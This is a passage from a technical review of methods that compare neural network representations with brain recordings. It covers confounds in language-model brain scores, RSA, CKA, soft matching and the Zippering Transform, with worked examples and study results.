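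To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about words. It has one unit per sentence, blurred so that neighbouring sentences in a passage have similar activations and sentences in different passages have nothing in common. With shuffled splits, their model outscored GPT2-XL. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in an experiment with 96 passages, and 62.7% in one with 72. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage in one set, their model can't predict anything. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones.

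Feghhi and colleagues then used contiguous splits to find out how much of GPT2-XL's score simpler features could explain. Their method, variance partitioning, fits the simple features alone and then together with GPT2-XL:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

In the 96-passage experiment, a sentence's length and its position in the passage gave an R² of 0.0147. GPT2-XL alone gave 0.0315, and adding it to length and position gave 0.0340. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0193, or 61% of its own score, and length and position accounted for the other 39%. The table shows the results of adding more features. Static word embeddings represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence.

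| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's score, 96 passages | Share of GPT2-XL's score, 72 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For GPT2-XL with random weights, position and length accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the score. An untrained network's activations contain information about both, because position is part of the input and summing activations over the words reveals the length. Its score is therefore not evidence that transformers are brain-like. In the second data set, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 81.6% of the trained network's score. In the third, GPT2-XL predicted the recordings no better than chance.

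Position and length are fairly clear confounds. Static word embeddings are less clearly so, because a brain area that processes language presumably represents what words mean. The results are strong evidence against attributing these scores to next-word prediction or to the processing of context, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the model and the brain share information about language. As *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out, features from a network that predicts words can predict activity in a brain that does not predict words.

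The same team later tested 45 models on these data sets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). With contiguous splits, they found no consistent advantage for transformers that read only from left to right. The correlation between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared when they excluded static embeddings, leaving only models that use context.

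They limit these conclusions to the three data sets, which is reasonable because only one of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had shuffled its splits. Reviewing an earlier version in *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffling had undermined the 2021 results but worried that readers would dismiss the whole approach. He pointed out that Caucheteux and King had found the correlation with word prediction in much larger samples, with about 100 people. He also suspected that the three data sets were unusual, with few participants and rather artificial sentences.

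### Is the match specific to human language?

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reached a more favourable conclusion using the 72-passage experiment. Parra compared text-trained transformers with three trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The protein models had much the same design and training objective as some of the text models, but their brain scores were at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. The main results also held when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 principal components, so they don't depend on the large number of measurements in a scan.

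This rules out the possibility that any trained transformer would score well, but it doesn't refute Feghhi and colleagues. Static word embeddings also come from human language and would presumably pass the same test. A model trained on text may also give similar activations to sentences on the same topic, which would raise its score on shuffled splits but wouldn't help a protein model. Parra used five 80/20 splits but doesn't say whether they kept passages whole.

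Parra also found that removing the networks' information about word order lowered their scores by up to 0.4, and took this as a sign that sentence structure matters. Another possible explanation is that networks represent everything else less well when they lose information they learned to rely on. The left-to-right models scored higher than the others (at best 0.65 against 0.46), but Parra averaged over all the words for the left-to-right models and used a single special token for the rest. Hadidi and colleagues found that such choices can determine the result of the comparison. When they used only the last token, 51.1% of their comparisons significantly favoured left-to-right models, compared with fewer than 10% when they averaged.

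*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter controls to other recordings, all of people listening to speech. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of nuisance variables, but none of those also beat the strongest of several further controls. These included random features that changed as smoothly over time as the real ones, and the model's own features shifted in time. One run of brain recordings did pass the test of similarity to another, which shows that the procedure could detect real structure.

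The result is less damning than it sounds, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with. When scores are close to zero, the best of several controls will often score highest by chance. Some controls, such as features from the wrong layer of the same model, also keep real linguistic information. Jia's result therefore shows that these analyses can't support a claim of alignment, which is roughly how Jia presents it.

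### The case against prediction benchmarks

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers and others, released in 2022 and published with commentaries in 2023) makes the general argument that a model can score well on benchmarks such as Brain-Score by using the wrong features. These benchmarks measure predictions over large collections of images but don't test which features produce them. When researchers test networks on psychological experiments, which vary one property at a time, the networks mostly fail to reproduce the human results. Bowers and others conclude that modellers should try to explain such experiments rather than compete for the best predictions.

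DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others replied that the critics had offered no better model, and that public benchmarks can include new comparisons with human behaviour. Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't refute the approach. They also stressed that a network makes predictions for any image, whereas most psychological theories cover only a narrow set of stimuli. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues responded in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They agreed that neural networks will be important for modelling vision, but still disagreed about how to judge how well the networks correspond to people.

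The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since a benchmark can contain controlled experiments. But to test whether a model responds to the right property, the score has to measure how the model's responses change when only that property changes. Adding an experiment's images to a larger pool isn't enough. Brain-Score's IT images already varied pose and background, but Malhotra and Bowers object that the benchmark ignored this and scored predictions across all the images together.

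### Safeguards and their limits

Contiguous splits are the easiest safeguard, and they work well against similarity between neighbouring measurements, but they can't remove a confound that recurs throughout the data. If brain activity changes from the first sentence of a passage to the last, a model that encodes position will predict the change in new passages too. Nastase suggests stricter tests, such as predicting responses to new stories, to words absent from the training set, or in people whose data weren't used to fit the model. These tests make it harder to succeed by memorizing, but a confound that is common in language generally would still raise scores.

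Variance partitioning can control for position and other confounds that researchers know about and can measure. Its weakness is variance that the confound and the model both explain. Suppose, in the boat example, that a better model encodes boats exactly as the neuron does, and so explains all of the neuron's variance. The water unit explains 64% on its own. Partitioning would attribute 64% of the model's score to water, even though the neuron doesn't respond to water. The same problem can arise in the electrode recordings, where activity rises over the course of a sentence. The researchers who collected the data linked this rise to the building up of meaning, so word position may predict the recordings partly because it correlates with something linguistic. Noise and small samples can also make a large model's unique contribution look too small, because its many weights are harder to fit.

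Researchers can avoid the problem of shared variance by using images in which the associated properties vary separately. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes a set of images that separated being an animal from looking like one. Networks represented whether something was an animal more strongly than how it looked, while human ventral temporal cortex did the opposite. This difference would be hard to see in ordinary photographs, where the two properties go together. But researchers can control only the properties they think of, and changing one often leaves others in place, as with texture in the background-swap test. Controlled images can also be so unlike everyday scenes that a model's failure on them is weak evidence about how well it explains ordinary vision.

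## Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment

Fitting a map can make a wrong candidate more like the target. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoid this by comparing the two systems without fitting a map. Both turn each system into a table with one row and one column per stimulus, then compare the tables. The systems can therefore have different numbers of units, and researchers don't have to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron.

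### From responses to a table of distances

In its basic form, RSA has three steps:

1. For each stimulus, list the responses of all the units or neurons. This list is the response pattern.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of patterns and put the distances in a table. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Do the same for the other system and correlate the two sets of distances.

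The four photographs used earlier (a brown horse, a grey mouse, a grey truck and a brown key) make six pairs. The target has one neuron for animals and one for size. The horse and the mouse differ only in size, so their patterns are 1 apart. The horse and the key differ in both respects, so their patterns are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Candidate B responds to size a tenth as strongly, so its patterns for the horse and the mouse are only 0.1 apart. Across the six pairs, its distances have a correlation of 0.50 with the target's.

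Candidate C does much worse. Its strong colour unit puts the horse and the mouse 3.16 apart, but the horse and the key stay 1.41 apart because both are brown. C's distances are large where the target's are small, so the correlation is −1, the lowest possible score, even though two of C's three units are exact copies of the target's neurons.

Negative scores also occur with real data. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used RSA to compare 37 networks with scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes. The vision networks received the photographs, and the language models received captions. For each network and brain area, they kept the best layer's score. Vision networks matched areas throughout visual cortex, but language models scored near zero or below in early visual areas.

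A positive score is not strong evidence for a model. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that physically similar images produce similar responses in almost any system, so even very different systems tend to have positively correlated tables. They recommend comparing each model's score with its rivals' scores and the noise ceiling instead of with zero.

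### The formula for CKA

CKA uses similarities where RSA uses distances. Let X and Y be the two tables of responses, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The similarities are the entries of the Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the two tables, so the score lies between 0 and 1. For B, the numerator is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01 and the denominator is about 1.00 × 1.41, so the score is about 0.71.

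| Candidate | Difference from the target | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 1 |
| B | size unit a tenth as strong | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | extra colour unit, three times as strong as the others | −1 | 0.16 |
| D | both units mix size with the difference between animals and objects | 1 | 1 |

The RSA scores in the table use straight-line distances and Pearson's correlation. With these choices, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the response patterns changes neither the RSA nor the CKA score. Reordering the units doesn't change them either, since it is a kind of rotation or reflection. D is a rotated and reflected copy of A, so both measures give it the same score as A even though its units are mixed.

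Both measures do change when a representation is stretched, as in B, or gains features, as in C. They also change when some units are duplicated. If A had two copies of its size unit, its CKA would fall to 0.95, although the second copy adds no information. Duplicating every unit would change neither measure, because it only doubles every entry in the similarity table.

Not all versions of RSA have exactly these properties. A common version measures the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation across units. Computing the correlation subtracts each pattern's average over units, and a rotation can change that average. Han and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to a version of RSA that corrects for dependencies between distances.

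### Should stretching count?

B's CKA score is almost 0.3 lower even though B contains the same information as the target. A later layer could multiply the size unit's activation by ten without losing any information. On this view, a measure should ignore every invertible linear change, as unpenalized regression does for the candidate's activations.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against measures that ignore every invertible linear change. Their practical objection is that, as they prove, such a measure gives the same score to all candidates that have at least as many units as there are stimuli, provided their responses to the stimuli are linearly independent. This happens because some invertible matrix turns any such candidate's activations into any other's. Many network layers have more units than an experiment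 has images, so the measure would be useless for comparing them.

They also argue that a feature's strength matters in a network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes the fastest progress along the directions in which activations vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components, so the relative strength of features is not arbitrary.

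Noise is another reason to give B a lower score. Suppose every unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target's size neuron responds at +0.5 or −0.5, so a single response almost always reveals whether the object is large. B's size unit responds at +0.05 or −0.05, so the sign of a single response is correct only about 69% of the time. A system that has to work with noisy units would therefore treat A and B quite differently. Without noise, a lower score for B is harder to justify.

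### Matching layers

The best-known evidence for CKA is a test of whether it can match corresponding layers in different networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, starting each copy from different weights. They then used several similarity measures to find, for every layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums in each system that correlate best with each other, was right at most 10.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

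The comparison was unfair to regression as neuroscientists use it. Kornblith and colleagues fitted the regression without a penalty and calculated R² on the same images they had used to fit it. Extra units can only raise such a score, and the first layer of their network has 16,384 units while the last one before the output has 64. Wide layers probably scored highest for that reason alone. A regression with a penalty, scored on held-out images, might have done much better.

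Kornblith and colleagues' own results for transformers support this suspicion. All layers in these networks have the same width, so none had an advantage in size, and the test used 75,804 words and word fragments. They took activations at four points within each layer. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer between 74% and 96% of the time, and regression between 37% and 84%. CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. The large advantage of CKA in the convolutional networks therefore seems to depend partly on the shape of those networks.

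*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the test with five ResNet-18 networks, and CKA was again highest between each layer and its counterpart. CKA is therefore good at matching layers between networks of the same design, but identifying the design itself is harder. In the tests with known networks, CKA picked the right architecture more clearly than regression did, but was no better overall at distinguishing convolution from attention.

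### Recovering layers and brain areas from noisy data

Schütt and colleagues tested RSA with realistic noise. They showed photographs to AlexNet and turned the activations of one layer into artificial brain scans. Each simulated voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures, was a randomly weighted average of nearby units' activity. They added the slow change in blood flow that scanners detect, as well as noise with realistic correlations over space and time. They then treated every layer of AlexNet as a candidate model.

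A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the right one in only 1.5% of comparisons. When the statistical test allowed for chance variation in both the people and the images, this happened in 0.3% of simulations. These low rates are not comparable with the recovery rates of Avitan and Golan, because they count only significant mistakes and leave out cases where a wrong layer came first by a small margin. The candidates also included the network that had produced the data, and Schütt and colleagues say that errors would be more common among more similar models.

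Their simulations also show how easily an experiment can wrongly favor one model. In one simulation, two models were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a sample of these. Tests that accounted for differences between people but not for the choice of stimuli found a significant difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people. Adding more people made this worse, because it measured the models' chance difference on the sampled stimuli more precisely.

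For the brain areas, they used scans of five people who had each seen 50 images 35 times. They used all the data to calculate each area's table of distances and treated these tables as rival models. They then drew smaller data sets from one area and added noise. With about 30 images and 16 repetitions, RSA could distinguish the areas. It could also distinguish six visual areas in mice from recordings of calcium activity, which rises when a neuron fires.

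This is good evidence that distance tables contain enough information to identify an area. But the test was favourable, because the correct model was a table from the same brains. A network that computes exactly what an area computes might still have different proportions of each kind of neuron, and its table would then be different.

### Reweighted RSA

One remedy for wrong proportions is to fit weights after all. In reweighted RSA, each feature k gets a weight wₖ of zero or more, and the squared distance between images i and j becomes

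d²ᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

Researchers choose the weights that best reproduce the target's distances. In the example, weights of 1 and 100 turn B's distances into the target's, and a weight of zero removes C's colour unit. All four candidates then score perfectly, so the measure can no longer distinguish them. Reweighting is still less flexible than a full linear map, because it can't mix features. If B were the target, no weights on D's two units would reproduce B's distances.

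Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with human IT. Fitting improved the match by 124%, while training had increased the variance the networks explained by 57%. Avitan and Golan's results on human choices suggest that such fitting makes the right network harder to recover, because weights on single units were enough to do so.

However, a comparison without weights assumes that the recording preserves the proportions in the model. Schütt and colleagues tested this assumption by analysing their artificial scans as if voxels didn't average over neighbouring units, and a wrong layer scored higher on average than the right one. Flexible models that allowed for several kinds of averaging avoided this mistake. Some fitted only four weights, one for each distance table, with the tables based on different assumptions about the scanner. A few weights that represent known uncertainties about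 measurement are easier to defend than a separate weight for every feature.

### Few stimuli and many units

CKA can be high for two systems that have nothing in common. If each system has many independent units, its response patterns to any two images are nearly orthogonal. Both similarity tables then have large values on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else, so the tables look alike whatever the systems do.

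For unrelated systems with normally distributed activations, n images and effective dimensionalities d₁ and d₂, the score comes out at roughly

CKA ≈ √[ d₁/(d₁ + n) · d₂/(d₂ + n) ]

With 3,000 independent units in each system, both dimensionalities are 3,000. The expected CKA is then 0.96 for 135 images, the number in Brain-Score's texture set, and 0.50 for 3,000 images. Real units vary together, which lowers the dimensionalities and makes the problem smaller. If both dimensionalities are 50, the expected CKA is 0.27 for 135 images and 0.02 for 3,000.

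This bias can also change how candidates rank. Suppose the target has dimensionality 50 and there are 135 images. An unrelated candidate with dimensionality 50 gets a CKA of 0.27, and an unrelated candidate with dimensionality 200 gets 0.40. CKA can therefore be biased toward high-dimensional candidates, as some researchers suspect linear regression is, even though CKA involves no fitting.

The usual correction leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the remaining sums so that the numerator averages zero for unrelated systems. Kornblith and colleagues mention an estimator of this kind by Song and others, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* argues for a corrected score on brain data. Because chance agreement now averages zero, corrected scores can fall slightly below zero. The correction removes the bias, but scores from few images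 remain imprecise.

RSA has a related problem with noise. Even if two images produce identical true responses, the measured patterns differ, so the distance between them is too large. Cross-validation solves this by using two separate sets of trials. If a₁ and b₁ are the responses to images a and b in one set, and a₂ and b₂ are the responses in the other, the squared distance is

d² = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

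The noise in one set is independent of the noise in the other, so its effect averages out. The estimate can be negative when the true distance is near zero. Schütt and colleagues also found that dividing each neuron's response by the size of its noise made the mouse brain areas easier to distinguish.

### Different measures, different winners

The model that ranks best may depend on the measure. Höfling and colleagues cite Soni and others (2024) for the finding that different measures rank models inconsistently. In their own results, the best networks matched a person's brain as well as other people's brains did in almost every area when judged by linear predictivity, which left little room for improvement, but not when judged by RSA.

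*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 networks with complete results on 69 metrics, most of them from Brain-Score. The average correlation between metrics was only 0.198. The two networks with the highest overall Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th on the neural part of the benchmark. They came out on top because of the behavioural part, where scores varied more. Averaging each network's ranks instead of its scores produced an order that correlated only 0.47 with the official one.

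Each metric behind the figure of 0.198 combined a formula with a particular data set, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement between formulas such as RSA and CKA. Some metrics concerned brain areas and others concerned human errors. A good model of V1 need not be a good model of IT, so low correlations are partly to be expected. It is harder to explain in this way why scores on the odd-one-out task correlated more highly with V1 scores than with IT scores or other behavioural scores. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the metrics are sound, similarity to human perception has several dimensions.

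Similarity measures disagree even on the same activations. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), notes that common measures differ on whether two networks with different starting weights learn similar representations. The paper proposes that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network does, and not to other changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Procrustes generally does better than CKA by this standard. It also describes an experiment that altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while hardly changing the network's function.

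### Which measures track behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, applied a similar standard to 19 vision networks, some of them untrained. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations for 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. Then they measured how often pairs of networks made the same decisions and the same mistakes, and checked which similarity measures were consistent with these results.

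Procrustes and linear CKA agreed best with behaviour, while linear predictivity agreed only moderately. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, Procrustes clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones, but linear predictivity did not. A measure that matches single units was better at separating convolutional networks from transformers.

The result is a fair argument against relying on linear predictivity to infer what a brain area is for. But including untrained networks probably helped Procrustes and CKA, since these measures separate trained from untrained networks well and the two groups behave very differently. The result also doesn't resolve the concern raised by Cloos and colleagues, who adjusted artificial data to raise the score, because Bo and colleagues compared networks that nobody had selected for similarity. CKA may be a poor target for optimization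 even if it is a reasonable guide to behaviour among ordinary networks.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that combining similarity measures recovered known groups of networks and the known organization of visual cortex better than any single measure did. However, a combined score is harder to interpret, because researchers still need the separate measures to find out what two high-scoring systems share.

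### CKA as a comparison of probes

Although CKA involves no fitting, it is mathematically a comparison of linear probes. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA, CCA and Procrustes can all be understood in terms of what a linear decoder can read from each system.

CKA measures how well two heavily penalized linear decoders agree, averaged over possible decoding targets. To see why, suppose we assign each image a random number and call the list of numbers z. A linear decoder trained to predict z from X with a very large ridge penalty has weights proportional to Xᵀz, so its predictions are proportional to XXᵀz. A decoder trained the same way on Y makes predictions proportional to YYᵀz. If we multiply the two sets of predictions image by image, add up the results, and average over many random lists z,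 we get a value proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. The denominator adjusts for the size of the predictions.

With no penalty, the same reasoning leads to CCA. An appendix by Kornblith and colleagues describes a measure that moves from CCA to CKA as the ridge penalty grows. Choosing between the two therefore largely means choosing how much a decoder can rely on weak features. B's CKA is 0.71 because a heavily penalized decoder can barely use B's size unit, though an unpenalized one could use it perfectly well.

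This also shows why CKA can be high when a weak but important variable is missing, since decoders for that variable make up a tiny part of the average. It is also unsurprising that CKA tracked behaviour in the study by Bo and colleagues, because they measured behaviour by the output of linear classifiers trained on the same activations.

This connection supports inferences in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as representational similarity approached its maximum, two systems became virtually certain to support nearly equal accuracy on a task, but many pairs with low similarity also supported nearly equal accuracy. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two systems can do different things. For example, C has a CKA of only 0.16 but supports every linear decoder that the target supports.

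### Equal scores with differently organized units

Decoders use the whole population, so decoder-based measures reveal little about how a system divides work among its units. Bertram and colleagues tested this with the digit-recognition networks mentioned earlier. To make units in an 800-unit layer specialize in particular digits, they added a training term that rewarded units for responding alike if they preferred the same digit and differently if they didn't. In the baseline networks, units typically responded to several digits to varying degrees.

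To describe the organization, they treated each unit as a point and placed units with similar responses close together. They then compared these clouds of points using Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which depends on how well the distances within one cloud can be matched to those within the other. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, with both versions compared to baseline networks.

| Measure | Baseline | Digit specialists |
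|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. RSA and CKA were still somewhat sensitive to the change. When Bertram and colleagues made the extra term five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while the similarity of unit organization fell to 0.284.

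Units that contributed to recognizing one digit were also less likely to contribute to recognizing others in the specialist network than in the baseline. In an earlier layer of the specialist network, groups of units with similar incoming weights were more likely to respond most strongly to the same digit. Both networks were right on more than 98% of clear images, but on heavily blurred ones the specialist network was right 28.2% of the time and the baseline 31.8%.

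Recordings from mice gave a similar result. Bertram and colleagues drew two samples of about 100 neurons each from 1,139 retinal neurons. One sample was spread across all the kinds of response, and the other was concentrated in ten groups of similar neurons. Compared with the full population, the spread-out sample had an RSA score of 0.89 and the concentrated sample 0.95. A researcher who relied on RSA would therefore have preferred the sample that covered fewer kinds of response.

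These experiments show that near-maximal RSA and CKA scores don't establish that two networks organize their units in the same way, and so can't establish that they have the same circuit. This also follows from the mathematics, since A and D have identical scores. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these measures to detect circuits. They show that trained networks can differ in this way, and that the difference can accompany a difference in behaviour, at least a small one.

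The experiments don't show that the specialist network uses a different algorithm. They estimated each unit's contribution from gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change, rather than by removing units. The extra training term also changed how selective the units were and how they were connected, so the effect on blurred images could come from any of these changes. The similarity of unit organization is not a test for circuits either. It compares the overall shape of two clouds without regard to which digit each unit prefers, and Bertram and colleagues have not yet checked it against pairs of systems with known circuit differences.

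## Matching single units and using brain-to-brain differences as the standard

RSA and CKA give candidates A and D the same score because both measures ignore rotations, yet only A has a separate unit for each of the target's neurons. To tell A from D, a comparison has to limit how it may combine units. The set of maps it allows is its transform class. One class is stricter than another if it contains some of the other's maps but not all of them. From strict to flexible, the usual choices are:

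- one-to-one matching, which pairs each unit with one neuron;
- soft matching, which extends this to systems of different sizes by letting a unit divide itself among several neurons;
- sparse regression, which predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of a few units;
- ridge regression, which can use a weighted sum of all the units;
- nonlinear networks, which can compute almost any function of the units.

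The order is approximate. Every one-to-one matching is a linear map, but sparse and ridge regression differ mainly in which weights they penalize.

### Soft matching

When two systems have the same number of units, one-to-one matching pairs the units to give the highest average correlation. A and B both score 1, because B's weak response to size doesn't affect the correlation. The best pairing for D averages only 0.71, because each of its units responds equally strongly to animals and size.

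C has three units for two neurons, so a pairing leaves one unit over. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, treat this as a problem of shipping goods from warehouses. Each of the candidate's Nₓ units sends out 1/Nₓ of the goods, and each of the target's Nᵧ neurons receives 1/Nᵧ. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from unit i to neuron j, and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, the score is

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ

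C's animal and size units each send their third to the matching neuron, where the correlation is 1. The colour unit must also send its third, but its correlation with both neurons is 0, so C scores 0.67. When the two sides have equal numbers of units, the best plan never needs to split a unit's share, and soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching.

A simpler method, semi-matching, drops the fixed supply and pairs each neuron with its most similar unit, even if other neurons are paired with the same one. The target then matches C perfectly. Under semi-matching, a wide enough layer can look similar to almost anything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two small networks that have nothing in common and a large one that contains copies of both. Semi-matching gives each small network a similarity of 1 to the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5.

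### Do the same units recur?

Matching units makes sense only if similar units occur in different networks or brains. Two networks could learn the same representational geometry but divide it among their units differently. Khosla and Williams tested this with small convolutional networks that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from different starting weights. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards random axes and recalculated the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas it should have stayed the same if the original axes were arbitrary. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures, and when one had learned from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

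Networks therefore seem to have privileged axes, probably because of the nonlinearity between layers. ReLU, a common one, acts on each unit separately and sets negative values to zero, so rotating the activations before it changes its output. But the match between networks is only better than chance, and many units may have no close counterpart.

Khosla and Williams then compared two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a transformer that took its input from a convolutional network with scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. Linear predictivity did not distinguish the convolutional networks from the transformers, and it ranked the networks similarly in all three high-level visual streams. Soft matching gave the convolutional networks higher scores than the transformers in the ventral stream. It also gave all four networks higher scores in the ventral stream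 than in the other two, as expected of networks trained to recognize objects.

That agreement with expectation is encouraging, but nobody knows the right answer for these brains. A voxel averages over many neurons, so a unit that matches a voxel might not match any single neuron. The final layer of a transformer has no nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, which could lower its soft-matching score regardless of what the model has learned about images.

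### Letting brains set the rule

One-to-one matching is also too strict because two brains would fail it, since the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues propose to allow exactly as much flexibility in matching a model to a brain as is needed to match two brains. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. A good model should match a brain using only those maps, as another member of the species would.

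Finding this class directly would mean searching through all possible sets of maps, with far more data than anyone has. Thobani and colleagues instead tried a range of existing methods, looking for one that accurately predicts the same area in another animal and still distinguishes different areas.

They started with simulated animals, which were copies of an AlexNet that models mouse visual cortex, trained from different random seeds. Each unit applied softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU, and then added noise like that of neural firing. Ridge regression between copies was only moderately accurate in the middle layers, even with 10,000 images, so the copies seemed to have learned rather different things.

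They hadn't, since the copies' activations were close to linearly related just before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity made the relationship less linear, and the weighted sums at the start of the next layer made it more linear again. Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering effect, and some theorems about when networks must converge build on it.

A small example shows how a nonlinearity can do this. Suppose one network has two units with inputs a and b, and a second network has a unit with input a + b. For three images, (a, b) is (2, −1), (1, −2) and (−1, −1). Before the nonlinearity, adding a and b predicts the second network's unit perfectly. After ReLU, the first network's outputs are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), while the second network's unit outputs 1, 0 and 0. No weighted sum of the first network's outputs plus a constant fits all three images. The third image requires a constant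 of 0, and the first image then requires a weight of 0.5 on the first unit, which gives 0.5 for the second image instead of 0.

The Zippering Transform gets round the problem by undoing the nonlinearity, applying a fitted linear map W, and putting the nonlinearity back:

ŷ = softplus(W · softplus⁻¹(x)), where softplus⁻¹(x) = ln(eˣ − 1)

This predicted one copy from another much better than ridge regression did. A seven-layer network fitted to a million images did hardly any better, so there was probably little left to predict. Nobody knows the exact nonlinearity of a real neuron, so Thobani and colleagues also built an approximate version for brain data. On the simulated animals, it was less accurate than the exact version but more accurate than ridge regression.

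### Keeping areas apart

Their measure of specificity is the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For one layer of one animal, a is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to all other layers. The numbers below are invented, and dissimilarity is 1 − R². A method that predicts the same layer with an R² of 0.9 and other layers with 0.5 has a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, which gives s = 0.8. If a more flexible method also reaches 0.9 for the same layer but 0.7 for the others, s falls to 0.67. For a very strict method with R² values of 0.2 and 0.05, s is only 0.16.

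The results for the simulated animals were similar. The exact Zippering Transform had higher specificity than ridge regression or soft matching. The seven-layer network was about as accurate as Zippering but less specific, because it also predicted the wrong layers better than Zippering did. Soft matching did badly on both measures because it could barely match a layer with its counterpart.

The mouse data were electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 animals shown 118 visual stimuli. Thobani and colleagues predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled recordings of the others. Soft matching was again the least accurate, ridge regression was much better, and approximate Zippering was best. Ridge regression and Zippering also separated the brain areas better than soft matching did. The small number of stimuli and recorded neurons limited the absolute scores.

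In people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity across seven visual areas. Zippering predicted about as well but no better, perhaps because voxels are too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinearity. Even the moderate restriction imposed by sparse regression reduced both accuracy and specificity.

### Does better prediction cost specificity?

Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting neural responses and identifying mechanisms. This result comes partly from the silhouette score, which falls when all similarities shrink in proportion. If every R² in the first invented case were half as large, s would drop from 0.8 to 0.27. The d′ statistic that Wu and colleagues used would stay the same, because the spread and the gap between the means would both halve. Thobani and colleagues' results also depend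 on scale. Zippering's advantage over RSA grew when they squared the RSA scores, although squaring positive scores doesn't change their order.

But this can't explain everything. They also measured how well dissimilarity tracks the number of steps between two layers or areas in the visual hierarchy. That correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, and soft matching did worse than ridge regression on it in human brains too.

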